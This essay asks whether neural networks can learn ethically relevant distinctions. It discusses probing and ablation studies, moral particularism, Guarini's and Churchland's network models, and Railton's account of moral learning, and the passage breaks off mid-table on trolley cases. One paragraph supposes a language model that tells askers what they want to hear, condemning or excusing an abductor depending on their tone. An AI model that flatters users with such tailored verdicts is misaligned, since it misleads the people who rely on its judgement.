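# Whether learned systems can make ethically relevant distinctions: meaning, generalisation and selective attention

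## What is an ethically relevant distinction, and what would it take to learn one?

An ethically relevant distinction is a difference between two situations that bears on how people ought to act in them or judge them. People usually draw such distinctions without effort, as when they tell a gift from a bribe or a surgeon's cut from an assailant's. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask whether a learned system, a machine whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than hand-written rules, can do the same. Peter Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) gives the practical reason for asking. Artificial systems increasingly make decisions in driving, home healthcare and hiring that people would not normally leave to someone with no sensitivity to ethical concerns.

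Acts that look almost the same can differ ethically. For example, an adult on a pavement might grip a screaming child by the arm and drag the child away. The adult could be a stranger forcing the child into a van, or could be pulling the child back after the child ran in front of a bus. A photograph taken at the right instant could look almost the same in both cases, and the child might have the same bruise the next morning. Yet nearly everyone judges the abduction gravely wrong and the rescue right, perhaps even obligatory. An abduction can also look quite different, with the abductor smiling and offering sweets, and be no less wrong.

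### Wrongness, and what makes an act wrong

The words "wrong", "cruel", "kind" and "permissible" name moral properties and express verdicts. Ethically relevant features are the ordinary facts about a situation that support a verdict by helping to make an act right or wrong. In the scene, these are the child's pain and fear, the approaching bus, the adult's purpose, whether anyone entitled to consent has done so, and what happens to the child in the next hour. The pain counts against the act in both versions of the scene, but in the rescue the danger that the adult averts outweighs it.

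Philosophers use the term supervenience for the way moral verdicts depend on facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second act could be right if it matched the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and all the consequences. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton said that nobody can invent a moral distinction that corresponds to no real difference in the facts, and that similar cases call for similar treatment. But some factual differences have no moral importance, such as a difference in the colour of a van.

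If verdicts depend on facts in this way, then there is a mapping from facts to verdicts for a learned system to learn. But supervenience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, is only a claim about what varies with what. It does not explain the pattern or guarantee that the mapping is simple enough to learn from examples. It also does not guarantee that the system has access to the facts that decide the verdict. If the photographer crops out the bus, two pictures may match dot for dot while the acts they show differ completely, and no amount of training will let a system tell the acts apart using only the pictures.

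This picture fits Railton's working definition of ethical sensitivity as a "robust, reliable capacity to detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features" of situations, actions, agents or outcomes. The definition excludes a system that raises an alarm whenever a child is gripped, because it detects distress but responds badly. It also excludes a system that sorts daytime photographs correctly but fails on those taken after dark, because it is not robust. The definition does not require the system to feel anything. It also leaves open how the capacity arises, though Railton thinks it grows out of general learning about causes and other minds.

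The awkward word is "appropriately". It is itself an ethical term, so nobody can test a system for ethical sensitivity without relying on some ethical judgement of their own. That does little harm where agreement is nearly universal, as with the child and the bus. It does more harm in contested cases, where a system and its examiner may simply disagree. (Railton uses "ethical" and "moral" almost interchangeably.)

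### How a deep neural network learns

Most of the learned systems discussed here are deep neural networks, which are stacks of layers, each made of many simple units. For a photograph, the input is a long list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result that depends on the sum, often the sum itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. The last layer's numbers are the answer, such as 0.3 for "rescue" and 0.7 for "abduction".

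At the start the weights are random and the answer is worthless. Training changes that by small corrections. Suppose the label on the photograph is "rescue". The training procedure turns the gap between answer and label into a single number, the error L, and then calculates for every weight w how L would change if w rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

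w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody writes a rule about children or buses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, says that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

A network's learning is stored in its weights and shows in the activity that an input produces. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who looked inside an early image network found that its first layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers. Here, it counts as a representation when it carries information about something and the network uses that information. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely, for any internal state.

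Language models and vision-language models come up constantly in research on machine ethics. A language model is a large network trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Nearly all current models of both kinds are transformers, a design in which attention layers compute how much each piece of the input contributes to the processing of another. A language model learns about abductions and rescues mainly from what people have written about them, including moral commentary. It may give the right answer about the gripped child because it learned the answer from that writing, so a right answer is little evidence that it could work out a case nobody has discussed.

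To find out what information a layer contains, researchers often use linear decoding, also known as linear probing. They show the network many scenes labelled as rescues or abductions, record the layer's activity h for each, and fit a weighted sum, v · h + b, that is positive for rescues and negative for abductions. If the sum also sorts held-out scenes correctly, the layer contains the information in an accessible form. Researchers use a weighted sum because a more powerful decoder might compute the distinction itself from information that the network has not organised. Even a weighted sum can fit noise, so careful researchers train a second decoder on randomly assigned labels and count only the margin by which the first does better.

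A decoder can also miss information that a network contains because researchers chose the wrong categories for the decoder to identify. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Decoders that read off which squares held black stones and which held white were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers used the categories "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

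The same caution applies to a discouraging result about ethics. In the experiments behind *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), researchers tried to decode a ten-number profile of how people sort cases into moral categories. At best, the decoder recovered about a quarter of the variation (an R² of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect). Care and harm were the easiest to decode, with an R² of 0.34. Either the models represent these categories only roughly, or they sort cases differently from the people who made the profile, and decoding alone cannot show which.

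### Carrying, using, and judging for the right reason

Suppose linear decoding succeeds on the gripped child, and some layer's activity reliably differs between abduction and rescue. The layer would then carry information about the difference, which is the least demanding of three achievements that people easily confuse. Something can carry information without judging anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the stock philosophical examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature.

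The next achievement is to use the information in reaching a verdict. A layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream ever reads, so a successful decoder does not establish use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for decoding and looks to interventions for help. One intervention erases the information. If w is the direction in the layer's activity that separates rescues from abductions, the experimenter subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along w:

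h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the network carry on from h̃. If the verdict on the child now wavers, the network was relying on what the experimenter removed. If the verdict stays put, the case is less clear, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another intervention copies the relevant activity from the rescue into the processing of the abduction and checks whether the verdict moves with it. A third simply pushes the activity along a chosen direction. The researchers behind *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with directions for several moral categories and shifted the models' moral outputs, which is evidence that those directions have influence.

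*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) suggests that a model can carry information about a distinction but make little use of it. The researchers tested 14 models on 227 pairs of short phrases, each pair differing in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. When asked whether a phrase was a matter of morality, etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence, the models favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time. So the models carry the information that theft is a moral matter and a rude remark a matter of manners. In eight of the models, the researchers then removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer, or swapped it for that of another standard, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the better version of each moral pair. In seven of the eight, the preference fell by only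 2 to 11%. Surviving copies of the information in other layers could make that figure too low, but the models still seem to form most of their preference without using the information that the matter is a moral one.

Liga and colleagues also found that many of the internal features that had seemed to mark moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. Deleting that word removed much of the apparent sensitivity to moral content.

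The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a requirement to information and use: a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. For example, an abductor might sprint across a busy road with the child. If the network's "rescue" activity appears, and the network then approves of the act as it would a real rescue, it makes sense to say that the network has got this case wrong. A theory of representation has to allow for such errors to help explain them.

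The most demanding achievement is reaching the fitting verdict because of the considerations that make it fitting. A language model might use the information that the adult means harm, but only as a clue to what the person asking would like to hear. It would condemn the abductor when the question sounds indignant and make excuses when the question sounds admiring. Its verdicts may be right nearly every time, since most people who ask about abductors are indignant. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 paper in *Nature*, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that moral performance is producing appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the *Nature* paper's term "facsimile problem" for the worry that a model may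 copy the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath.

May and colleagues would test for moral competence by changing details of a case and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. In spring 2026, May judged that AI systems did not yet have moral competence, though future ones might. One reason for doubt was a finding that models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice rather than open-ended. Passing every such test would show that a model's verdicts track the right features, but more tests would not settle the philosophical question of whether judging for a reason requires anything further.

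### Meaning, generalisation and selective attention

To get that far, a learned system has to meet three demands, and the scene on the pavement makes all of them.

The system must represent what the scene means, including how events affect the people in it and what those people are trying to do. A network that registers only "adult, child, arm, street" has no basis for a verdict, even though its list is correct. The verdict depends on relations and on facts that no camera records directly: the bus will reach the child in a second or two, the child is terrified, and the adult is deliberately pulling the child away from the danger. Railton treats intent as central to understanding any action because it distinguishes an accident from ill will and helps an observer predict what will happen next.

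A system that has learned an ethically relevant distinction must generalise, meaning that it must perform correctly on cases that differ from those in its training. Suppose that in the training photographs every rescue happened to include traffic and no abduction did. A network could then score perfectly by detecting vehicles, a cue that researchers call a shortcut. It would mistake an abduction beside a main road for a rescue, and it would fail to recognise a rescue when a grandmother snatches a toddler's hand from a hot stove, where there is force and a scream but no vehicle. A person who understands why the rescues in the photographs were right could judge the stove case without further teaching. The system should also judge the same act the same way whether it is shown in a photograph or described in a written report.

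It must also attend selectively, giving priority to the features that matter and setting the rest aside. A real street contains shop signs, other pedestrians, a dog, and the adult's expensive coat. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that typical test scenarios for language models come with their morally relevant features already highlighted, so they cannot measure whether a model would find those features in noisy, unfiltered information. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, argues that a system must settle which aspects of a situation count before it can apply any norm, and that nobody has a general method for doing this or a unified computational account of how humans do it.

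A fixed list of relevant features would not be enough to make ethically relevant distinctions, because which features matter depends on the situation. The weather is usually irrelevant to judging an adult who grips a child in the street, but it matters if the pavement is icy and the adult is holding on because the child is sliding toward the kerb. To notice that the ice matters, a system must already understand what ice does to a small child near traffic, so selective attention depends on a grasp of meaning. Grasping meaning also depends on selective attention, because a system that concentrates on the coat and the shop signs may never work out what the adult is doing.

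## Can ethical distinctions be learned from cases without rules?

If ice matters on one pavement and the weather is irrelevant on another, writing rules for judging such scenes would take a long time and might never be finished. Ethics is codifiable if someone could, in theory, write it out as a finite set of principles that lead from ordinary facts to moral verdicts. The utilitarian principle that an act is right when it maximises happiness would be a very short code. If engineers had a correct code, they could program a machine to apply it, and the machine wouldn't need to learn from examples. Otherwise it has to learn from cases. But if no rule underlies the cases, they might have nothing in common for a learner to find, and then learning would fail too.

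### Duties that conflict, reasons that change sides

The British philosopher W. D. Ross took a middle position in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross proposed a set of "prima facie duties", kinds of conduct such as showing gratitude that are always obligatory in some sense, though a weightier duty may override them. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) describes a typical conflict, in which someone on the way to a lunch they promised to attend comes across the victim of a car accident. On Ross's view, the promise still counts, but helping the victim counts for more. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. A follower of Ross can therefore write down which features count for or against an act, but must use judgement to weigh them.

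Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects even the list. He holds that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one context may count against it in another, or not count at all, a claim philosophers call holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. Its funniness is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. A receptive audience enables the humour to count, and a gloomy mood that needs breaking makes it count for more. Particularists conclude that morality does not depend on general principles. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the same encyclopedia, describes the view they want to replace, that a moral person is someone who has learned enough sound principles and can apply them skilfully.

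The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* names exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, as the chief motivation for particularism. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), a critique of the view, gives an example. Breaking a promise seems wrong, but it seems right if it was necessary to save a life, and wrong again if many more people died as a result. A rule about promises would need another clause at each step, with no obvious place to stop.

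Holism alone does not rule out a code, however, because a rule may determine how a consideration counts in each case. Kant arguably held a holist view with such a rule, on which promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such rule would hold only by a "cosmic accident".

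Selim Berker raises a different objection. Berker imagines a function that takes in all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against an action, and returns the verdict. Berker argues that particularists have to deny that anyone could express this function in finite terms, which makes it hard to say what "counting in favour" means. A trained network is a finite list of weights, so whatever function it computes has a finite expression. A network that judged every possible case correctly would therefore refute these particularists, but one that judged most ordinary cases correctly would not, because they could say that the network's verdicts are wrong in other cases.

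### Categories without a shape

Suppose someone lists cruel acts in purely non-moral terms: pulling the wings off a fly, laughing at a stammer, leaving a letter unanswered. John McDowell claims that however long the list grows, there may be no way to say in those terms what groups these acts together and excludes others. An outsider who had studied the list would not know how to continue it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the moral. Some ordinary categories are shapeless too. As McNaughton and Rawling observe in *Naturalism and Normativity*, tin openers are physical objects, "but their grouping escapes physics".

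McDowell holds that people can continue the list because they share a way of life, including a sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and what calls for forgiveness. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in China who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch him perform several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still have no idea why the term applies.

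This would be a serious problem for a system that could learn only from physical descriptions. It would be less serious for one that also learned how people respond, because shared responses are themselves a regularity. Builders of large models trained on people's moral judgements are in effect counting on that regularity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that moral categories are shapeless. On the weak version, the meaning of a word such as "cruel" contains no non-moral formula. On the strong version, nothing non-moral unites cruel acts at all. If only the weak version is true, someone who knew which acts are cruel might still discover what unites them, much as a chemist discovers what unites samples of water. Only the strong version casts doubt on whether the distinction can be learned, and we cannot establish that version by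 reflecting on what words mean. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that the appearance of shapelessness comes from general factors that are not specific to evaluation. If so, moral categories pose no special obstacle to a system that can already learn other loose categories.

### Must the cases share a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think the way people learn moral words shows that there must be a pattern. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts wrong, and later applies the word to acts that nobody has discussed in front of the child. No finite mind could do this by storing a separate verdict for every possible act. They argue that the best explanation is that the acts share something and the child has latched on to it.

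The shared property can be complex. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Tennis resembles chess in one way, for example, and chess resembles patience in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if F1, F2 and F3 are these overlapping features, all games share the property of having F1 or F2 or F3.

They add a second argument, which starts from the fact that people apply words because of how things are. Someone who defends abortion and condemns infanticide must explain how they differ. If right acts shared no pattern that could be described in non-moral terms, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

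Dancy had already addressed the charge about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted for the sake of argument that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that this requires similarities that only a believer in principles can accept. Tsu bases one reply on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that people learn the features of typical birds, which untypical birds may lack. Tsu answers the second argument with the example of jade, a word people apply consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

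Both examples count against the idea that all members of a category share a property, but they do little to show that a learner could manage without any regularity. Closeness to a typical robin is a regularity in the facts about birds, and a learner with samples of both minerals could sort new stones. Jade fits the view of Jackson, Pettit and Smith rather well, since it consists of two compact patterns joined by "or". Tsu counters that a property such as "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to interest anyone, and that "stealing or killing" would be an equally trivial account of wrongness. That is a fair complaint about moral theory, where a principle should explain why acts are wrong, but a learner doesn't need a pattern that explains this.

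### A pattern too complex to state

Perhaps the cases share a pattern that is too complex for anyone to put into words. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who builds small neural networks, calls a moral standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for a person to reason with consciously. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, and Guarini suspects that even one volume would be too much. A computer might still be able to use a principle that long. The Debian 4.0 operating system ran to more than 200 million lines of code, which Guarini estimates would fill about a thousand volumes.

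With an unsurveyable pattern, learners would still have something to learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, but the particularists would be right that nobody can write the rules down in a usable form. In a later paper (*Topoi*, 2013), Guarini describes a version in which features tend strongly to count one way and learners could not master the cases without those tendencies, but no surveyable list covers the conditions under which the tendencies hold. Guarini thinks that neither thoroughgoing particularism nor thoroughgoing generalism would then be true, but presents this only as a possibility.

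Jay Garfield has objected that if the pattern linking ethical cases is enormously complex, finite people could not learn it. Networks that learn to tell faces apart weaken the objection somewhat, since nobody can state the pattern they learn either. But there is still a limit on how complex the pattern can be, because a learner who stored one as long as the list of cases would just have memorised the list. To carry a learner to new cases, the pattern must be far shorter than a list of all the cases it covers, though it may be much too long for a person to read. Experimenters can look for such a pattern by keeping some cases out of the training and checking the system's verdicts on them.

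Dancy would not have to change his view either, because he objects not only to the length of the principles. He also denies that the tendencies behind them hold by necessity, and a learner's success can show only that the cases so far have been regular. The possibility of such a learner therefore answers the question about learning much better than the question about what morality is. It also has a practical drawback, since nobody could read and check the standard that such a machine applies.

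### Churchland's prototypes

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland, who draws on neuroscience, offers a theory of what a learner might have instead of rules. He first raises three problems for the idea that moral knowledge consists of rules. One is that many social animals know what their group will tolerate, though they have no language in which to express a rule. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will give the food back. Churchland also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, whose stroke destroyed her capacity for language. She could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

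Another problem is that skilled people cannot put their skill into words. A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but this leaves out nearly everything the novice needs, such as how to tell which teammate that is.

The remaining problem is speed, because even a player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one in time to use it. Churchland calculates that in chess, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead two moves by each side means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking ahead four means 30⁸, or more than 600 billion. A computer can search on something like this scale, but brain cells manage at most about a hundred cycles a second, which is too slow to do it one step at a time.

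Churchland proposes that people learn prototypes, which are typical kinds of situation. The brain stores each prototype as a pattern of activity that its learned connection strengths produce. Understanding a new situation means assimilating it to the closest prototype. In Churchland's example, a schoolchild sees Johnny slip a banana out of Michael's lunch bag. Within a second the child takes it as theft, expects Michael to be upset and a row to follow, and thinks somebody should step in. The child may be mistaken, because Johnny may be taking back a banana that Michael stole earlier. When enough details fail to fit, the child abruptly switches to a different prototype and sees the whole scene differently.

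On this theory, moral disagreement is often about which prototype fits a case. Churchland points out that people who argue about abortion start by citing rules but soon turn to whether an early fetus is more like a mindless cluster of cells or a defenceless person.

The three problems count heavily against the idea that people consciously consult rules, but less against the idea that moral judgement has a rule-like structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that a speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state a rule, even if rules govern the grammar. Churchland's animals and Aunt Betty fit either account. In this essay, Churchland also supports the prototype theory with an illustration, not an experiment. He sketches a network with 4,096 input cells, 80 cells in the middle layer and five output cells, one for each of five emotions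 in a face. The sketch shows how connection strengths could sort cases without an explicit rule about faces, but it does not show whether moral situations would sort as neatly.

### Four cases that no fixed weighting fits

The case of the gripped child is a small example of a distinction that a network can make and a simple tally of reasons cannot. Let f be 1 if the adult uses force on the child and 0 if not. Let d be 1 if the child is in danger from something other than the adult and 0 if not. Suppose there is no time to shout, so only force can avert the danger. The adult's conduct is then wrong when exactly one of f and d is 1.

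To give each feature a fixed weight, we choose numbers w_f, w_d and b, and call the conduct wrong whenever w_f·f + w_d·d + b is greater than zero. The fifth column of the table gives the condition those numbers must meet for each case. The last three columns are for a network with a hidden layer, which sits between input and output.

| Scene | f | d | Verdict | Fixed weights must satisfy | u | v | u + v |
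|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult walks past a child who is safe | 0 | 0 | not wrong | b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The adult drags a safe child towards a van | 1 | 0 | wrong | w_f + b > 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The adult watches the bus approach the child and does nothing | 0 | 1 | wrong | w_d + b > 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The adult drags the child out of the bus's path | 1 | 1 | not wrong | w_f + w_d + b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

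No numbers can meet all four conditions, because adding the two middle ones gives w_f + w_d + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w_f + w_d + 2b ≤ 0.

The network gets round this with two hidden units:

u = max(0, f − d)

v = max(0, d − f)

Unit u is active when there is force without danger, and unit v when there is danger without force. The output unit adds their activations and returns "wrong" if the total is above one half, which gives the right answer in every row. Training can find weights that do the same, though with so few units it sometimes gets stuck before finding them.

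The example also shows why Churchland places prototypes in a network's inner activity and not in its input. A simple way to make a prototype is to average the known cases of each kind. On the raw features, the wrong cases and the harmless cases both average (½, ½), so the two prototypes are the same point and cannot separate the two kinds. In terms of u and v, both harmless cases sit at (0, 0) and the wrong ones average (½, ½), so each of the four cases is closer to the correct prototype.

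If the rescue is missing from its training, a tally of fixed weights can fit the other three rows perfectly, but it must then mistakenly classify the rescue as wrong. Those rows require w_f + b and w_d + b to be positive and b to be zero or less, so w_f + w_d + b must be positive too. A network with a hidden layer can fit the same three cases and classify the rescue either way, and the three cases don't determine which.

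This shows that a system with no explicit moral rules can handle a feature whose effect reverses with context. Adding force makes the conduct wrong when the child is safe, but stops it from being wrong when the bus is coming. A learner therefore does not need each feature to count the same way in every case, which is a large part of what Dancy wanted to establish in the debate about particularism.

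The example does not prove that morality has no principles. One short rule, "wrong when exactly one holds", codifies all four cases. A critic of holism can also point to the hidden units. "Force without danger" and "danger without force" each have a fixed weight of 1, so perhaps these larger facts were the real reasons and always counted in the same direction. A follower of Ross could instead add a third feature, s, for danger that the adult averts by force. The sum f + d − 2s also gives the right verdict in every row. On that reading, force counts against the rescue just as it counts against the abduction, but averting the danger outweighs it. All these accounts give the same verdicts, so the verdicts cannot show whether a reason has reversed direction or has merely been outweighed. A person also did most of the task beforehand by choosing the two features and leaving out everything else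 on the street.

### Guarini's networks

Distinguishing between such readings requires looking inside a trained network, as Guarini did. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might explain how people learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini took up the suggestion and used the result to argue against Dancy.

The network in the 2013 paper, the Moral Case Classifier, has 57 units: 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 1 output unit, and 24 context units that hold a copy of the hidden activity as a kind of working memory. It receives each case one phrase at a time. The cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, two acts, killing and allowing to die, six motives and eight consequences. A typical case might be that Jill kills Jack in self-defence. The target output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training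 worked far better when the network classified each part of a case as it came in than when it classified the case only at the end, and some networks learned only in the first way.

Guarini concentrates on cases that resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. The training set included four cases in which it was permissible to allow someone to die to free a person from a burden that others imposed, and four in which it was impermissible to kill for the same purpose. The network then gave the corresponding verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind. Guarini reports no accuracy figure for the full set of 267.

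Guarini examined why the network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible. The network might treat the combination as an indivisible whole, which would suit a very strong form of holism. Or killing might count against the act and freedom from the burden in its favour, with killing counting for more. Guarini tested this by giving the network fragments. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained directly on that case. When a meaningless filler replaced the act and only freedom from a burden remained, it classified the case as permissible. Each feature therefore had the expected effect on its own.

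Fragments cannot show what the features do in combination, so Guarini also examined the hidden layer. Each case produces 24 numbers there, which can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini looked for the direction along which the points vary most, and permissible and impermissible cases fell on different sides. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards one end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from a burden moved it towards the other.

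Guarini then measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden lay from each group, with a measure called Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the case, μ is the average of the group, and Σ describes how the group spreads in each direction, so a gap counts for less in directions where the group varies a lot. The case lay closer to the permissible group, even though the network's output was "impermissible". According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but the final weights keep both directions and change their sizes, so that killing outweighs freedom from the burden. If the combination were an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why it lay near the permissible cases.

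Guarini therefore distinguishes two kinds of contributory standard. A strong standard fixes both the direction and the amount of a feature's contribution, which is the kind of tally that fails on the four-row table. A weak standard fixes only the direction. Killing, for example, counts against an act both in murder and in a just war, while planning might make the murder worse but make the killing in war less bad by keeping it within limits. Guarini thinks that weak standards describe the network best.

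The broader argument against Dancy is that if features had no tendencies outside the particular cases in which they occur, a learner could not apply anything from old cases to new ones and would amount to a giant lookup table. Dancy's own view is more moderate, since he allows features to have a default direction that context can reverse. Guarini challenges this view with an example in which people in a cave can escape only by killing a man stuck in the entrance. The case seems morally closer to one in which they must gravely wound him than to one in which they need only ask him to move. That makes sense if killing still counts against the act even when saving everyone outweighs it. But Guarini concedes that Dancy can say the same, by holding that killing keeps its default direction here. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that saving lives cancels the reason not to kill,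 but it doesn't show that nothing else could cancel it.

The training cases came already labelled, and a network that learns from verdicts in which killing always counts against an act will tend to organise its hidden layer accordingly. The four-row example shows that networks can also learn a reversal when the verdicts contain one. So Guarini has shown that a network can generalise using features with stable directions, and has given a good reason to think that some stability is necessary. Whether a real moral reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another depends on which verdicts are correct, and training a network on given verdicts cannot show that.

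Guarini also acknowledges that the network is limited because it receives its morally relevant features ready-made. The descriptions "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, but anyone who understands autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life, can see that both acts violate it. A network whose training did not include the concept of autonomy cannot detect this similarity. Guarini suggests that another system would have to infer what the descriptions leave out and supply it to the network, and doubts that one network could do everything involved.

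## Is ethical sensitivity part of general learning?

Railton thinks the general learning system that teaches children how cups fall and what adults are about to do can also supply what Guarini's ready-made phrases left out. If so, a machine that became good enough at learning about people would acquire much of its ethical sensitivity in the process, and engineers could not easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

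### From prediction to other people's interests

Railton starts with language. Many theorists once held that children hear too little speech, and get too little teaching, to learn grammar without an innate module for it. Railton replies that infants hear a great deal of speech and constantly predict it. Within weeks of birth they begin to expect some sounds to follow others, and they pay more attention when these predictions fail. Correcting the failed predictions pushes a learner towards representing the structure behind the sounds, because knowing the structure lets it predict better with less effort.

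People have hidden structure too. A father walking to the fridge may want milk or may have left his keys there, and his next action depends on which it is. By nine months infants can discern a person's goal from behaviour, and by 12 to 16 months they can relate means to goals and follow another person's attention. Later they grasp that others may have different desires, then different beliefs, and eventually that others may hold false beliefs or hide their emotions. A child may begin by using her own mind as a guide to everyone else's, but she will keep misjudging people if she assumes they all share her preferences, such as a love of bananas.

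Foraging animals build one map of their surroundings centred on themselves and another that is not, and Railton thinks infants map the social world in a similar way. They watch how adults treat third parties and use what they see to decide whom to learn from. Ethical evaluation needs representations of this kind, which record who helps, who harms and what others care about, even when none of it affects the infant. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton called these representations "quasi-moral" and described how children of three or four use them. The children obey a substitute teacher who says that pupils must raise a hand before speaking, but if the teacher says that they must jab a pencil into the child next to them, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child.

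To connect prediction with action, Railton cites the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Let S be the state of a system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome that the two produce together. A regulator is good, in their sense, if it keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The theorem says that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

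That is a thin sense of "model". Railton means an inner model of a system's underlying structure, which an agent can run forwards to simulate its options and backwards to learn from results. The theorem does not require such a model. It also applies whether or not the outcome is good for anybody. For example, the entropy is zero in a nursery where every baby cries all day. Flexible agents probably do need rich models of the people around them, but the evidence for that comes from the research on infants rather than the theorem.

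A learner also needs some starting dispositions, which Railton calls priors. One is curiosity. A curious infant is uncomfortable when an expectation fails, even if nothing is at stake for her, and she responds by looking harder instead of expecting less. Another is default trust. An infant cannot check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them first and correct them later. She also has to trust adults before she has proof that they are reliable, because otherwise she would miss the experiences that could provide it. Railton compares this initial trust to opening a game with a cooperative move. The trust becomes more selective as evidence accumulates.

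Young children trust others by default, and they also cooperate by default. In their second year, toddlers spontaneously try to help a stranger finish a task the stranger has failed at, and after a successful joint task they share the proceeds with their partner. Railton counts this willingness among the basic faculties of learning, alongside perception and memory, because most of what people know comes from other people.

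### Trolleys and roommates

Railton draws evidence about adults from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes in a way that leads to one other person's death. Over several years, he presented versions of it to undergraduates in large ethics lectures at the University of Michigan, and they answered confidentially on wireless keypads. He added two cases of his own, Beckon and Wave, to the familiar ones. He also asked students how their trust in a roommate would change if they learned that the roommate had intervened.

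| Case | How the agent saves the five | Should the agent do it? | Trust in a roommate who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley to a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% yes | Mostly unchanged |
| Loop | Diverts it to a sidetrack that rejoins the main track, where a large worker's body stops it | About 80% yes | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | Waves the five off the track, but another worker follows the same gesture onto it and dies | 70–90% yes | Mostly unchanged |
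| Footbridge | Pushes a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path | About 75% no | 70–80% say it would fall |
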